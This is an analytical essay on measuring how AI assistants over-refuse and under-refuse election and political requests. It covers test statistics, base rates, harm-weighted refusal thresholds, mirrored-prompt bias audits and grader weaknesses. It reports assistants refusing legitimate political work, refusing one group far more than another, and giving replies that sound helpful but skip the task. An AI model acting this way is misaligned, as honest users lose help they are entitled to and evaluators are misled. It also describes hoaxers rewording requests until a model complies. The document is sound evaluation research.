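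The completion rate indicates how much damage a model could do if it failed to refuse, and the refusal rate measures how often it refuses. Anthropic gives no exact figure for either, and doesn't report whether the same models would run an honest get-out-the-vote drive.

Anthropic also measured how often Claude searched the web when users asked about the midterms. Opus 4.7 did so 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. Six months later, however, the Dewey Square researchers found Claude wrong on a third of voting questions. The two tests may have used different versions of Claude, and their questions differed. Still, searching helps only if the assistant finds the right county's page and reads it correctly, so a company should check whether the answer is right as well as whether the assistant searched.

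### How much 300 prompts can show

A model that gets a perfect score on 300 legitimate prompts may still refuse some honest requests. If it wrongly refuses 1% of them, it has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of answering all 300. So after a perfect score, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate of wrongful refusal is below about 1%. If the model had wrongly refused one of the 300, the limit would be about 1.6%.

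When a model makes no mistakes on a test, testers can estimate the upper limit of its error rate by dividing three by the number of prompts. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 prompts without a mistake. A company can generate that many with a model in an afternoon, but if they are all versions of the same op-ed request, the test will mostly measure how the model being tested handles op-eds.

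The same limit applies to the 300 harmful prompts, with worse consequences, because a hoaxer can keep rewording a request. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of getting the hoax. Testing each harmful request only once does not measure this cumulative risk.

### A million requests

Even a low rate of wrongful refusal affects many people, because nearly all political requests are legitimate. Suppose an assistant receives a million political requests, stops 95% of the deceptive ones and refuses 2% of the legitimate ones. These figures and the two shares of deceptive requests in the table are illustrative.

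| Share of requests that are deceptive | Deceptive requests stopped | Deceptive requests missed | Legitimate requests refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% |

The assistant turns away about two honest users for each deceptive one in the first row and 21 in the second, although it is equally good at telling them apart in both. The real share of deceptive users may be even lower than in the second row. At the violation rate in Anthropic's one-week sample of political conversations, the assistant would turn away about 60 honest users for each deceptive one.

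*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but OpenAI acknowledges that most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. A company measuring over-refusal should divide its wrongful political refusals by the number of legitimate political requests, because dividing them by all responses will also produce a tiny number.

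The table also shows which mistakes a company can find through random checks. In the first row, a reviewer who reads 1,000 refused requests will find about 676 that the assistant should have accepted, but would have to read about 2,000 accepted requests, on average, to find one hoax. Measuring over-refusal with random checks therefore takes little work. To find the missed hoaxes, the company needs reports from election offices, searches for linked accounts and tests with prompts it already knows are harmful.

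Automated refusal counts also need checking. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that open-source tools for detecting refusals perform much worse than proprietary models. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which the filter at first missed 20 refusals because the model had typed "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the filter recognized only straight ones.

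### Weighing the errors by harm

Choosing a threshold requires weighing the harm each error does as well as counting the errors. Suppose a company could stop 99% of deceptive requests instead of 95%, but would then refuse 3% of legitimate ones instead of 2%. In the table's first row, it would stop 400 more deceptive requests and refuse 9,900 more legitimate ones, or about 25 for each additional deceptive request stopped. That might be worth it for a text that sends thousands of people to vote on the wrong day, but it wouldn't be for a disputed description of a tax vote.

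Let D be the harm of helping with a deceptive request, R the harm of refusing an honest one, and p the probability that a given request is deceptive. Helping does an expected harm of p × D and refusing does (1 − p) × R, so refusing is better when p is greater than R ÷ (R + D). The ratios below are invented to illustrate this rule.

| Request | Harm of wrongly helping, compared with wrongly refusing | Refuse when the chance of deception exceeds |
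|---|---|---|
| A text about when or where to vote | 49 times as great | 2% |
| A realistic clip of a candidate | 9 times as great | 10% |
| A disputed claim about a candidate's record | One quarter as great | 80% |

If 1% of requests are deceptive and the filter from the million-request example flags one of these, the flagged request has a 32% chance of being deceptive. On these ratios, the assistant should refuse the voting text and the clip but still write the disputed claim. If only 0.1% of requests are deceptive, the chance falls to 4.5%, and the assistant should refuse only the voting text. A single threshold for all political content would be too lax for the voting text or far too strict for the disputed claim.

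An assistant that stops a voting text when the chance of deception is as low as 2% doesn't have to refuse it. It can look up the polling hours, which usually settles whether the text is true and delays an honest user by only a few seconds, so R is small. No lookup can settle whether a subsidy counts as "taxpayer-funded abortion", so stopping that claim usually means refusing to help an honest campaign make its argument, which makes R larger. D is also smaller, because the campaign's opponent can answer the claim the next day.

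The quality of the refusal also affects R. Studies cited in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* found that users generally prefer refusals that give a reason and suggest an alternative. A mistaken refusal does less harm if the assistant declines one line of an ad and writes the rest than if it rejects the whole ad.

Any threshold implies a ratio between these harms, whether or not the company has worked it out. Nobody can measure the harms exactly, and a company could pick a ratio to justify whatever it already does, but writing the ratio down lets other people object to it. The company should also set the ratio for a type of request, such as a voting text, before seeing which party sent one.

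### Mirrored prompts

A company could have low rates of both over-refusal and under-refusal and still treat one political side worse. The usual test is to send mirrored prompts, two requests that differ only in their politics. One might ask for an op-ed supporting a sales tax and the other for an op-ed opposing it, with the same length and the same public records as sources.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It considers gaps of a point or two too small to mean much.

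Having Claude grade Claude is a weakness. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which reused Anthropic's pairs to test its own models, warns that a grader may favour the writing of a closely related model. Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude's even-handedness grades 92% of the time. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was only 85%.

But two graders can agree and still be wrong. Anthropic found that GPT-5, acting as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of replies even though one sounded helpful and neutral but never did the task. For a user who needs an op-ed, that reply is effectively a refusal. The grading instructions should tell graders to check whether each user got what they requested before checking whether the two replies match.

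An average score also doesn't show which side was treated worse. If 95% means that 68 of the 1,350 pairs were uneven, those pairs might split equally between left and right or nearly all favour one party. The grader in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) records the direction and size of each difference, so a company can see whether the errors cancel out.

The mirrored prompts also need varied wording, because people on opposite sides use different terms, and a test written entirely in neutral language would not show whether those terms change the replies. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked the same questions about "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", along with similar pairs of terms. Across three closed models, changing the term moved the reply to the other side of the issue in 4.2% of pairs.

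Changing the country named in a request can reveal as much about a model's refusals as changing the party. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared Chinese and American models and found that overall refusal rates weren't enough to show a distinctly political pattern. But the Chinese models responded very differently when otherwise identical requests named China instead of another country.

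Mirrored prompts work best where both sides have a case that informed people would defend, as with a sales tax. Some requests have no fair opposite. An assistant should treat a request to argue that machines switched the votes in Georgia differently from a request to argue that they didn't, because the hand count supports the second claim. If a company scored that difference as bias, it would be training its model to treat true and false claims alike.

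### Whether refusals count as bias

Bernard doubts that refusals are a sign of bias, though OpenAI includes "political refusals" among its five measures of bias. His doubt is reasonable when an assistant declines to discuss the sales tax with anyone, since that is unhelpful but doesn't take a side.

An audit that discards refusals before scoring will miss a model that refuses only one side. In a study by Kashif and colleagues, one small model, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Researchers commonly discard such replies because they contain little text to grade. When Kashif and colleagues put them back, most of their bias-detection tools rated the refusals as harmless, so the group with more refusals looked better treated than it had when refusals were excluded.

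They recommend reporting refusal rates for each group separately from the bias in completed answers. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test that uses mirrored prompts about countries in conflict, likewise has its grader both label refusals and score bias. Reporting the two separately would settle most of the dispute over counting. Suppose one assistant refuses 6% of requests from each party's supporters, and another refuses 1% from one party's and 4% from the other's. The first has the bigger over-refusal problem, but only the second is biased. A single score would rank one assistant above the other without showing that their problems are different.

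OpenAI counts a refusal as bias only if it lacks "a valid justification" under its own rules for its models. That is a sensible way to check whether a model follows its instructions, but not whether the instructions are fair. A company that banned all criticism of data centres could have its model refuse every request for such criticism and still record no political refusals. Outside auditors should therefore count every refusal first, then separate those the policy requires from the model's mistakes.

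Equal refusal rates can still favour one side. If an assistant declines every request about immigration, a party that campaigns on immigration loses more help than a party that campaigns on hospitals. Mirrored prompts won't reveal this, because the assistant refuses both prompts in each pair. The company would have to compare refusal rates across issues and check which campaigns depend on the issues its assistant avoids.
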